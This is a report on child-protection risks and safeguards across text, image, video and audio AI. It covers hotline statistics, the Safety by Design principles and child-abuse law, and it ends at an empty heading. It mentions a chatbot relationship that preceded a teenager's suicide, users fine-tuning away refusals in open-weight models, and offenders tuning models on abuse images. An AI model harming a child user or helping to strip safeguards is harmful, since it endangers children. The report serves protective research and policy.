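# Child safety in generative AI: how risks and safeguards differ between text, image, video and audio

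## What are the four modalities, and what does child safety mean for each?

Generative AI is software that produces new content after training on a large body of existing content. A model's modality is the kind of data it takes in or produces, which can be text, still images, video or audio. Child safety here mainly means protecting children from sexual abuse and exploitation. This includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which most laws and industry documents define as images or video. It also includes grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust in order to abuse the child, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to spread real or fabricated sexual material of a person to obtain money, images or acts. Children who use AI systems themselves face further risks, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement to self-harm. Models of any modality can contribute to these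 harms, but the type of file involved differs, so software built to inspect photographs cannot check a chat log.

### How the four kinds of model work

A text file is a sequence of characters, which a language model handles as tokens, or numbered words and fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a reply of a few paragraphs. The earlier conversation is part of the input, so a reply late in a long exchange depends on much of what came before it. The meaning of a message also depends on its context. For example, a question about someone's age is ordinary between classmates but a warning sign when it comes from an adult stranger.

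A still image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds about 3.1 million numbers. Most image models generate pictures by diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and teaches a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate, which is guided by the user's words. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end. Some newer ones build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. Image models can also combine things that appeared only separately in their training data, an ability known as concept fusion. This lets a model draw an astronaut on a horse, but it also means a model may be able to depict abuse without having trained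 on images of it.

A video is a sequence of still frames, usually with a soundtrack. Ten seconds at 24 frames a second is 240 frames, or about 755 million numbers at the size above. If a model generated each frame separately, faces and objects would flicker and change shape. Video models therefore commonly treat the clip as a single block with height, width and duration, compress it, and remove noise from the whole block at once.

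An audio file stores a waveform, which is a series of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second. At 24,000 measurements a second, ten seconds of speech is 240,000 numbers. A typical speech model turns text into a compact description of the sound, and a second network turns that description into a waveform. Some models can also imitate a particular person's voice from a recording the user supplies, which is called voice cloning. Because audio doesn't show a face or body, people and software have to guess a speaker's age from pitch, rhythm and choice of words.

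### Children depicted, children contacted, children who use the system

People can use AI to depict a child who has never used it. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates from ordinary photographs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, uses the case to show the limits of controls on the user. Age checks and parental settings apply to the account holder, and the girls had no accounts. A restriction on what the app would produce could have protected them. Depiction mostly means images and video, although a cloned voice or a sexualised story about a named child also depicts someone.

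Other children come to harm because an offender who uses AI contacts them. The offender may use a text model to write messages or an image model to fabricate a picture for blackmail, while the child sees only a message from another account. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, cites a Thorn survey in which 13% of sextortion victims in the United States said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. The offender both depicted and contacted these victims, so they belong to two groups. Protecting them requires action from both the company whose model made the picture and the messaging service that carried the threat.

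When children use AI systems themselves, they mostly use text and, increasingly, voice. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a chatbot character over several months and died by suicide. Such an exchange can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so a filter that scores messages one at a time can miss it. The researchers call for evaluating whole sessions, giving guardians some view of how the child uses the system, and mandatory escalation when a child shows signs of crisis.

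How the harm divides among the three groups is uncertain. In Jiao and colleagues' data, the largest category of harm to individual children is dignity and representation, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm follows with 409. But the data cover every kind of AI, including recommendation systems and a school weapons detector, and only incidents that became public. Fake nudes that spread through a school are more likely to make the news than a child's dependence on AI that develops at home over a year.

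### The seven points at which a safeguard can act

Safeguards can act on the training data, the model, the request, the output, the user's account, the platform where content spreads, and the report to a hotline, which is a body authorised to receive and assess reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Suppose a teacher uploads a photograph of the school garden to a commercial video service and asks for a ten-second narrated clip, starting from that photograph, of a child planting a bean.

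The developer screened the training data long before this. Developers can compare each file's short fingerprint with those of known CSAM (hash matching) and can run classifiers, models that score content for a property such as nudity or apparent age. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway uses both, along with moderation by language models, to keep all sexual content, whether of minors or adults, out of training. If these filters worked, the teacher's model was trained on material showing gardens and children, but not on pornography.

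The developer then tests the model and trains it to refuse. Because producing the real material would be a crime in most places, testers often use lawful stand-in concepts, a method called proxy testing. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) write in *Safety by Design*, a progress report for Thorn, that Google wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child-safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Google's tests covered all four modalities.

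When the teacher presses the button, a classifier reads the request, and other software checks whether the photograph matches the hash lists or shows signs of abuse not yet on any list. The words mention a child but nothing sexual, so the request passes. It might have been refused if a pupil had been standing in the garden. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it predicts whether an uploaded picture shows a minor and restricts edits if it does. This helps protect the children in the pictures but also blocks some lawful requests.

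The service can scan the finished clip before the teacher sees it. It can also mark the clip's origin with a watermark, which is a signal in the content that software can later recognise, or with a signed record under an open standard called C2PA. McDowell reports that Runway attaches C2PA signals and concedes that they are not a complete solution to misuse.

At the account level, a service can look for patterns that a single innocent-looking request would not reveal. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that systems look for repeated probing and respond by slowing the user down or escalating the case to staff. A service can also treat children's accounts differently from adults'. Jiao and colleagues want voice cloning, intimate roleplay and photorealistic editing of real people switched off by default for minors, with age checks stronger than a typed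 date of birth.

Once the teacher posts the clip on the school's social media page, a different company holds the file. That company can match hashes, read the origin record if it survived the upload, and act on complaints. Search engines, app stores and sites that host models also belong to this stage because they determine which tools people can find.

No one has a reason to report the clip. If a reviewer at the service had confirmed CSAM, the service would have reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US hotline. Runway submitted 516 such reports in 2025, according to McDowell. OpenAI wants each report to state the modality and whether the content is AI-generated, suspected to be AI-generated, or of unknown origin. For a suspected attempt to entice a child, it asks for enough of the chat to make the meaning clear, because investigators often can't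 act on an isolated excerpt. Hotlines may lawfully hold confirmed files, and they share hashes with the companies that filter training data and uploads.

All of this assumes that a company runs the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company checks requests, scans outputs or closes accounts. Users can also remove the refusals a developer built in by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from openly released models, according to Kale and colleagues. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore argues that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse and that training, distribution and use each need their own measures.

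The incident data support the same conclusion. Jiao and colleagues assigned each of the 1,331 incidents one main failure, tracing 196 to the model's behaviour and 779 to how people and institutions deployed or governed the system. They treat this split as provisional, and their coders agreed only moderately on the labels, but the gap is wide enough that some relabelling would not close it.

### The Safety by Design principles

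The best-known attempt to get companies to cover the whole chain is a set of voluntary principles that Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology nonprofit, published in April 2024. Ten companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July (Thorn, 2024), and the outsourcing company Teleperformance promised to help its clients comply. Hugging Face and Inflection appear on the cover of the accompanying paper but not among the signatories.

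That paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), sorts the commitments by stage. During development, companies commit to cleaning the training data, stress-testing the model and making its output traceable. At deployment, they commit to detecting abusive content and conduct, hosting models responsibly and publishing safety information about them. Afterwards, they commit to keeping abusive tools off their platforms and search results, funding research and continuing to fight CSAM on their services. Signatories also agreed to report on their progress. A few smaller signatories did so quarterly from July 2024, and Thorn (2025) then moved all participants to a yearly cycle.

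The first annual update, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025), reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to produce abuse imagery, and filed hundreds of thousands of reports with NCMEC, some about AI-generated material and some not. They also showed users millions of warning and deterrence messages. It also reports that ordinary pornography filters can miss CSAM, that almost no openly released model carries a durable mark of origin, and that hosting sites and search engines do not consistently check for abusive tools.

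These totals are hard to interpret. The companies supplied the figures, and Thorn did not verify them. A count of blocked attempts cannot show whether a safeguard works without the number that got through, and a rise could reflect better detection or more abuse. The totals also depend heavily on a few participants. In the full report by Portnoff and Simpson, a single hosting platform accounts for 338,292 blocked prompts. Thorn is not a disinterested auditor either, because OpenAI and others use its detection software. The lists of unfinished work are more informative, because companies had little to gain from publishing them.

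On modality, the 2024 paper is less even than it first appears. It announces that its opportunities for prevention exist "regardless of data modality (i.e. text, image, video, audio)", and IEEE, the engineering standards body, repeats the phrase in its description of a standard that grew out of the principles. The individual provisions are narrower:

| Provision in the 2024 paper | Text | Image | Video | Audio |
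|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI-generated CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wider definition of child sexual exploitation material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping children and adult sexual content apart in training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of what a model can produce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marks of origin in the output | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The wider category includes grooming messages, sextortion messages and sexualised audio of children, so a signatory that makes only text or speech models still has to look for these in its training data and test for them. But a company could sell a voice-cloning model, leave its output unmarked and still comply with the wording of the principle on origin.

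Thorn justifies that principle by the needs of investigators, who search enormous numbers of pictures for a child in present danger and lose time on children who do not exist. The argument is weak for chat logs but fairly strong for recordings, because an investigator who hears a child's voice also has to determine whether the child is real. Some companies have gone further than the text requires. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that its applications for generating audiovisual content must include a robust mark of origin. Even so, sound still tends to be left out. When OpenAI listed the modalities across which offenders operate, in April 2026, it named text, image and video.

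## Where does harm arise in each modality, and how much of it is known?

Most data on AI and child abuse cover images and videos. Hotlines were already counting abusive photographs and videos when image generators appeared, and they began including AI-generated files. No comparable counts exist for text or audio, even though grooming and blackmail depend heavily on messages. Hotline figures therefore can't be used to rank the four modalities by harm. They can show how fast some kinds of imagery are growing, although a large part of the best-known increase has little to do with AI-generated material.

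### Routes to harm

Grooming and sextortion take place largely in text. Offenders can use AI to write messages, and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the US hotline's page of data and guidance, warns that they can also use it to create fake social media accounts for approaching children. Text models can also give harmful advice to both offenders and children.

Crimes committed through messages can be as grave as those involving AI-generated pictures. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States have taken their own lives after financial sextortion, in which an offender obtains a sexual picture and demands money. Offenders often need only a fake profile to get the picture, but AI also lets them extort children who never sent one. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender then fabricated one and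 used it to demand real ones. The usual advice to children, never to send such a picture, doesn't protect them from this.

Still images also harm children whom no stranger contacts, as when classmates alter their ordinary photographs. The Almendralejo case was much smaller than the wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the British hotline the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), describes that wave as affecting schools, universities and even the military. It reports that 92% of the victims were teenagers or in their twenties, and that more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

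Image models can prolong the harm to survivors of past abuse. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have fine-tuned models on those recordings to make new images of her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the IWF cites, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. The survey predates today's image generators, so it measures the harm of circulation in general. AI adds to that harm by putting new images of the same people into circulation.

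Video can do all the harm that still images do, with the addition of motion, and some of the most severe AI-generated material that analysts now see is video. Audio can deceive a child directly when a cloned voice imitates someone the child trusts, in a recording or on a live call. A synthetic voice of a child can also make an abusive video more realistic, and the IWF reports that offenders increasingly combine image and audio tools.

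### The British count of images and videos

IWF analysts assess individual files against British law. In 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF reports this as a 26,385% increase, which is so large because the 2024 count was so small. The AI videos are more usefully compared with all the videos that analysts confirmed as criminal in 2025, which the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* puts at 63,682. They equal about 5% of that total, up from almost nothing a year earlier.

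The AI videos were also more severe. Analysts placed 65% of them in Category A, the most extreme of the three categories used in Britain for illegal material, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. One likely reason is that generating a video, unlike filming abuse, doesn't require access to a child. Part of the difference could also come from where analysts found the files, since dark web forums and commercial sites carry different material. Neither group of videos is a random sample of what exists.

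The newest figures cover only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025. Because the 40% figure compares six months with twelve, it understates the increase in the monthly average, which nearly tripled from 376 to about 1,050. Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex, a share similar to that of earlier years.

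These two sets of IWF figures differ slightly. Subtracting the 3,443 videos from the 8,029 files leaves 4,586 images for 2025, which is 74 more than the later release reports. Analysts may have reclassified some files or removed duplicates. The gap is under 2% and doesn't change the trend. But a reader who compared 6,310 with 8,029 would be comparing images alone with images and videos together, and would badly underestimate the growth.

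A bigger uncertainty is how much of the material the IWF sees. Its analysts find images on the open web and on dark web forums, but offenders also generate them on their own computers and exchange them over encrypted networks, which hotlines cannot monitor. The IWF also says its experts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. They could easily record an equally realistic image of a child they don't know as a photograph. Such errors should become more common as models improve, so the count of AI material is probably too low, and the undercount may grow.

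File counts also do not measure the capacity to make more. In December 2025, analysts examined one dark web forum that offered 202 models adapted for abuse, some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Each model can produce any number of images, and these are counted only once someone posts them where an analyst can find them.

### What the American reports contain

NCMEC's figures are far larger but much harder to interpret. Its reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A report is a notice from a company or a member of the public. It may contain many files or none, and several reports may concern the same child.

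Reports surged in the first half of 2025, to more than 440,000 according to Kale and colleagues and 485,000 according to *The New York Times*. Amazon filed about 380,000 of them and later told Bloomberg that none concerned AI-generated material. It had been scanning data from outside sources before training its models, and its software had reported apparent matches with known abuse material. The surge first drew attention at mid-year, and journalists and lawmakers repeated the *Times*'s description of a flood of AI-generated images for half a year before Bloomberg asked Amazon what was in its reports.

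The misunderstanding was possible because NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a written request that a model had refused, or an old photograph of a real victim found in a training set. In January 2026, after Bloomberg's story, Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the half-year's reports involved no AI-generated material. Some may have involved no abuse material at all. Amazon said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive matching threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

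NCMEC published a breakdown for the whole of 2025 in March 2026, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data, with nothing investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
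| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | over 133,000 |

Possible known material in training data therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the 1.5 million reports. Only about 7,000, or 0.5%, plainly concern finished AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC prefers a figure of 182,000 for offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material, which combines the three categories about users. But in 145,000 of those reports, the user started with a file that was already CSAM. NCMEC describes this category in one place as altering or manipulating the file and in another as engaging with or altering it. The broader wording might cover a user who uploaded an abuse image and got nothing back. That would still be a serious offence, but the report wouldn't show that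 AI had produced anything.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" and called this good news. The later breakdown supports that conclusion for finished material but not for attempts, since there were tens of thousands of reports of people trying to make abuse images with commercial services. Those reports result partly from safeguards working as intended, and they provide little information about what people do with models on their own machines.

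Even the earlier growth is less certain than it looks. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon ticked the AI box on those as well, they would make up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports. Figures for 2026 will also be hard to compare with earlier years. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in the first months of the year, and NCMEC is rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail. A fall in the total could therefore simply reflect better forms and fewer false matches.

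Amazon and NCMEC disagree about who caused the confusion. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed for action (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, and that a reporting form cannot make a company disclose details it chooses to withhold. Both points are fair, but neither helps the children in the genuine matches. Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, asked where the data had come from in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Without an answer, nobody can remove the material at its source, and other developers may collect it again.

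The number of files that NCMEC's own staff have labelled as AI-generated is a better guide to the amount of AI-generated imagery than the number of reports. Staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged just over 11,000 in the same three years, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. The labelled files are a small fraction of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent in 2025 alone. The count is also a minimum, because staff can't inspect every file and, like the IWF, have difficulty telling good fakes from photographs.

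The confusion continued after the correction. In November 2026 Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh and the University of New South Wales, announced an 8,411% rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally" on the front page of its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). That percentage matches a rise from 4,700 reports to 400,000, and 400,000 is NCMEC's 1.5 million reports minus Amazon's 1.1 million. Childlight therefore seems to have left out the Amazon reports, as it should. But the data come from one American system, and most of the remaining reports don't establish that anyone generated anything.

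Childlight is more cautious in its full analysis than in its headline. It warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge and that AI's role is unknown in more than 200,000 of the reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). It recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and material that mixes real and synthetic parts. These categories would help investigators as well as statisticians, because an altered picture shows a real child whom investigators may need to find.

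### Why text and audio barely appear

NCMEC's breakdown places chat-based exploitation in a residual category of about 3,000 reports. The CyberTipline received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, including more than 80,000 of sextortion, but nobody knows how many of those offenders used a language model to write their messages. Unlike some images, copied text usually carries no trace of the software that made it, and a child who reports a conversation can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

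The total number of enticement reports doesn't measure AI's influence either. It rose by more than 150% in a year, but the United States had begun requiring companies to report enticement in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of the increase to that law. More offending and more use of AI would also raise the total.

Audio is even harder to find in the data. The IWF's totals cover images and videos. NCMEC divides the files it receives into 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million "other files", which would include sound recordings among other file types. A synthetic voice on a video's soundtrack counts as part of the video, and a deceptive phone call may leave no file at all. The lack of audio statistics is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare.

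### What children report in surveys

Surveys can reach children who never contacted a hotline. In a Thorn survey cited by Kale and colleagues, one in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nude images. The United States has roughly 21 million people of that age, so the rate would imply more than a million victims. NCMEC knows of about 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM. The two numbers measure different things, since a teenager can answer yes without having seen the picture, and the picture may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Most victims evidently never reach a hotline, or reach one without anyone recording their names.

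UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure, because projecting survey answers onto whole populations magnifies small errors.

Survey results on sextortion differ. In an Australian survey of young people by Wolbers and colleagues (2025), 41% of victims said the offender had digitally manipulated the blackmail material. In Thorn's American survey, 13% reported the use of AI. The questions were different, since digital manipulation includes editing without AI, and victims often have to guess how a picture was made. Neither figure includes threats written by AI, which victims would be even less likely to recognise.

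Both figures are also shares of a group, so the number of children they represent depends on the group's size. Childlight reviewed 147 studies from 60 countries and estimated that nearly one child in ten experiences sexual extortion online (Salivio, 2026, *Childlight warns of rising online sexual abuse of children*). That estimate covers all sextortion, not only cases involving AI. If AI played a part in even an eighth of cases, the number of children affected would be far higher than any figure in the hotline data. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because it multiplies an American percentage by a global one.

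British children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential service that works to take them off the internet. By early October 2026 it had received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The 2025 figure is about a fifth of the 1,894 submissions the service received that year. These counts are small compared with the survey estimates, and they depend on children knowing that the service exists. Their advantage over most other counts is that each report comes from the child in the picture.

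The IWF cites research by the UK Safer Internet Centre in which 60% of young people feared that someone would use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them, ten times the share of American teenagers who said it had happened. Such fear can itself be a harm, for example if girls stop posting photographs of themselves, but it doesn't show how often the abuse occurs.

### Does wholly synthetic material cause harm?

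When a picture shows a real child, the harm doesn't depend on how someone made it. Classmates can mock the child and offenders can blackmail her whether or not the scene took place. People disagree about material in which no real child is recognisable. Some argue that it does less harm because nobody was abused to make it, and that it might reduce harm if people with a sexual interest in children used it instead of recordings of real abuse.

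The IWF says no evidence supports the idea of a safe substitute. It argues that such material strengthens existing sexual interest and may lead some viewers towards contact with children. Its main figures come from a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children of people who viewed CSAM on the dark web. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said viewing had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact.

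Those numbers are alarming, but they can't settle the question. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey predates realistic image generators, covered CSAM in general and had no comparison group. People who already wanted contact with children may be more likely to view such material, in which case viewing it would be a sign of risk and only partly a cause. The IWF's observation that AI-generated files often appear alongside recordings of real abuse is more direct evidence. It suggests that people who share AI-generated material are adding it to their collections rather than switching to it, but it doesn't cover people who view only synthetic images and post nothing.

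The category is also narrower than its defenders assume. According to the IWF, offenders routinely train models on existing abuse images. A picture from such a model may resemble no particular child and still depend on recordings of real children being abused. The claim that nobody was harmed therefore holds only when a model learned from lawful data and combined concepts from it to produce the image. This is possible, but few users could verify it, and viewers usually have no way to check.

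Investigators also lose time on children who don't exist. Kale and colleagues add that partial edits of real recordings make it hard to tell whether abuse is still going on. This harm doesn't depend on what viewers do next. It grows as the images become more realistic, and it falls on children who have no connection with the synthetic images.

The case for harm is strong for images that show or derive from real children, whatever one's view of the other risks. For other synthetic images, the best-supported harm is the burden on investigators. There is no direct evidence that using these images leads people to abuse children or substitutes for abuse. Researchers can't test either effect experimentally, because they would have to give participants material that is illegal in many countries. They would instead have to spend years following people already in treatment or under supervision, and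 compare those who had used only synthetic material with those who had used recordings of real abuse or neither.

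## Which modalities does the law cover, and who may test models?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the central criminal offences for child sexual abuse material apply to images and video, while Malaysia, Canada and Australia also cover writing and sound. If an output is illegal, anyone who tests whether a model can produce it risks committing the crime. Text and speech models are therefore often easier to test lawfully than image and video models.

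### American law turns on a "visual depiction"

US federal law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. This includes photographs, video, computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. The definition does not cover stories or sound recordings, even explicit ones.

A separate statute, section 1466A, covers obscene pictures of children, even if the child doesn't exist. The pictures don't have to be realistic either. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon. But even this statute requires a visual depiction.

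Text and audio fall under general obscenity law instead. Under the Supreme Court's *Miller* test, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Words alone can qualify because the test includes works that "describe" such conduct. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld convictions that included obscene emails without pictures. The federal ban on transporting obscene material also covers articles capable of producing sound. However, prosecutors must prove every part of the test, which they needn't do for a photograph of a real child. Companies also have no federal duty to report obscene stories to NCMEC, which is another reason text rarely appears in hotline data.

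Crimes committed by communicating with a child don't depend on modality in the same way. Enticing a minor into sexual activity is a federal crime whether the offender types, telephones or uses a cloned voice, because the offence is what the offender does to the child.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers some pictures that CSAM law misses. A fake nude of a classmate, for example, may not show the "sexually explicit conduct" that CSAM law requires, since nudity alone isn't enough. The Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable minor, real or AI-made, to humiliate or harass the child or for sexual gratification. Publishing carries a maximum sentence of three years, and threatening to publish is also a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that receive a valid request have had 48 hours to remove intimate pictures published without consent. The Act also applies to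 platforms where users share audio files, but it only requires them to remove visual depictions, so it doesn't help a girl whose classmates clone her voice to make a sexual recording.

### What the court decided in *United States v. Anderegg*

On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing, in his own home, obscene AI-generated images of non-existent children (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). The charges that he produced and distributed such images and sent them to a minor still stand.

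The court relied on four Supreme Court cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) removed constitutional protection from sexual material made with real children, obscene or not, because making and circulating it harms them. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) therefore let states punish possession of that material even at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban that covered virtual images made without a real child, even if they were not obscene. The images in *Anderegg* were virtual and obscene, a combination that none of these cases had addressed. The judges had to decide whether to treat them like other obscene material, which *Stanley* lets people possess at home, or like recordings of real abuse.

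The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that viewing them could normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real recordings, and that realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The appeals judges wrote that they had "some misgivings" about applying that decision to today's technology, but considered themselves bound by it.

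The Supreme Court had left room for a different result if the government could show a much stronger and more direct link between virtual images and the abuse of children. According to the appeals court, prosecutors only repeated their arguments, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive. The lack of evidence on whether synthetic material leads to abuse therefore directly affected the ruling.

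In a concurring opinion, two of the three judges raised an argument that the government had not made. They suggested that if image models learn from recordings of real abuse, demand for the models' output might increase demand for those recordings. This seems a more promising argument for prosecutors because it is based on protecting real children, as *Ferber* and *Osborne* are. Prosecutors would still need evidence about how the model in question was trained.

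The ruling doesn't protect people who make or share obscene images, and it doesn't cover altered pictures of real children, which the Supreme Court distinguished from virtual images in 2002. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of using AI to produce obscene images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury convicts Springfield man* (2026). *Anderegg* gives company testers almost no protection, because they generate images and do so outside the home.

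### Britain's rules on photographs and other images

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children, including film, and "pseudo-photographs". *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet on the new policing law, quotes the definition of a pseudo-photograph as an image made by any means "which appears to be a photograph". A realistic AI-generated picture fits this definition, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the child exists. Possession at home is also a crime.

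Drawings, cartoons and other pictures that don't look photographic can be "prohibited images" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. That offence has a higher threshold because the picture must be pornographic, be grossly offensive and show certain content.

For text and sound, British prosecutors use broader laws on obscene publications and indecent messages. Possessing a guide to abusing children is also a crime. According to the factsheet, this offence did not previously cover guides to making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, and Parliament has amended it to include them. The guide may be in any recorded form. The new Scottish version, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), has a defence for people who had not "read, viewed or (as appropriate) listened to" the item and had no reason to suspect its contents. A spoken guide or a saved chatbot answer could therefore count.

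The same Act creates an offence aimed at the models. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) recorded by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that AI-generated CSAM was already illegal but the fine-tuned models that helped offenders make it were not. The new offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, or for facilitating their creation, including programs, electronic information and online services. The maximum sentence is five years. As of late August 2026, the offence was not yet in force.

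The Act contains no general exemption for AI developers, although the government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Developers are protected mainly because the offence covers only models made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, which wouldn't normally include a general image model that an offender misuses. A person who possesses or supplies an abusive model also has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A site operator that hosts such a model for a user loses its protection if it learns what the model is and fails to remove it promptly.

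The offence concerns only the generation of images, and in Scotland it covers only generators of photographs and pseudo-photographs. Throughout the United Kingdom, the offence would not cover a speech model adapted to produce sexual recordings in a child's voice, unless prosecutors could show that someone had adapted it to help make abusive video.

### Countries that include writing and sound

Malaysia's Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 defines child pornography as a representation that may be "visual, audio or written", or any combination of these. Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations, written material and audio recordings, with separate conditions for each. Writing counts, for example, if its dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of sexual activity with a child. Australia's federal Criminal Code covers material that depicts or describes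 a child in specified sexual or abusive ways, if reasonable people would find it offensive. The material can take any form capable of constituting a communication.

| Law | Images and video | Text | Audio without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal CSAM law | Covered | Obscenity law instead | Obscenity law instead |
| England and Wales, image offences | Covered | Other offences | Other offences |
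| EU directive of 2011 | Covered | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |
| Canada, Criminal Code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Australia, federal Criminal Code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Malaysia, 2017 Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A broad definition lets prosecutors act against a sexual recording in a child's voice without first proving that it is obscene. It also covers more fiction and private writing. Canada's Supreme Court addressed this problem in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) by making an exception for written or visual works that people create alone and keep solely for their own use. It is unclear whether a story or picture made with a commercial model counts as someone's own creation.

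A company that offers the same model worldwide can't rely on one country's definition. An output that is lawful or only possibly obscene in California may be child abuse material in Sydney. Designing the product for the broader definition would be simpler, and safer for children.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

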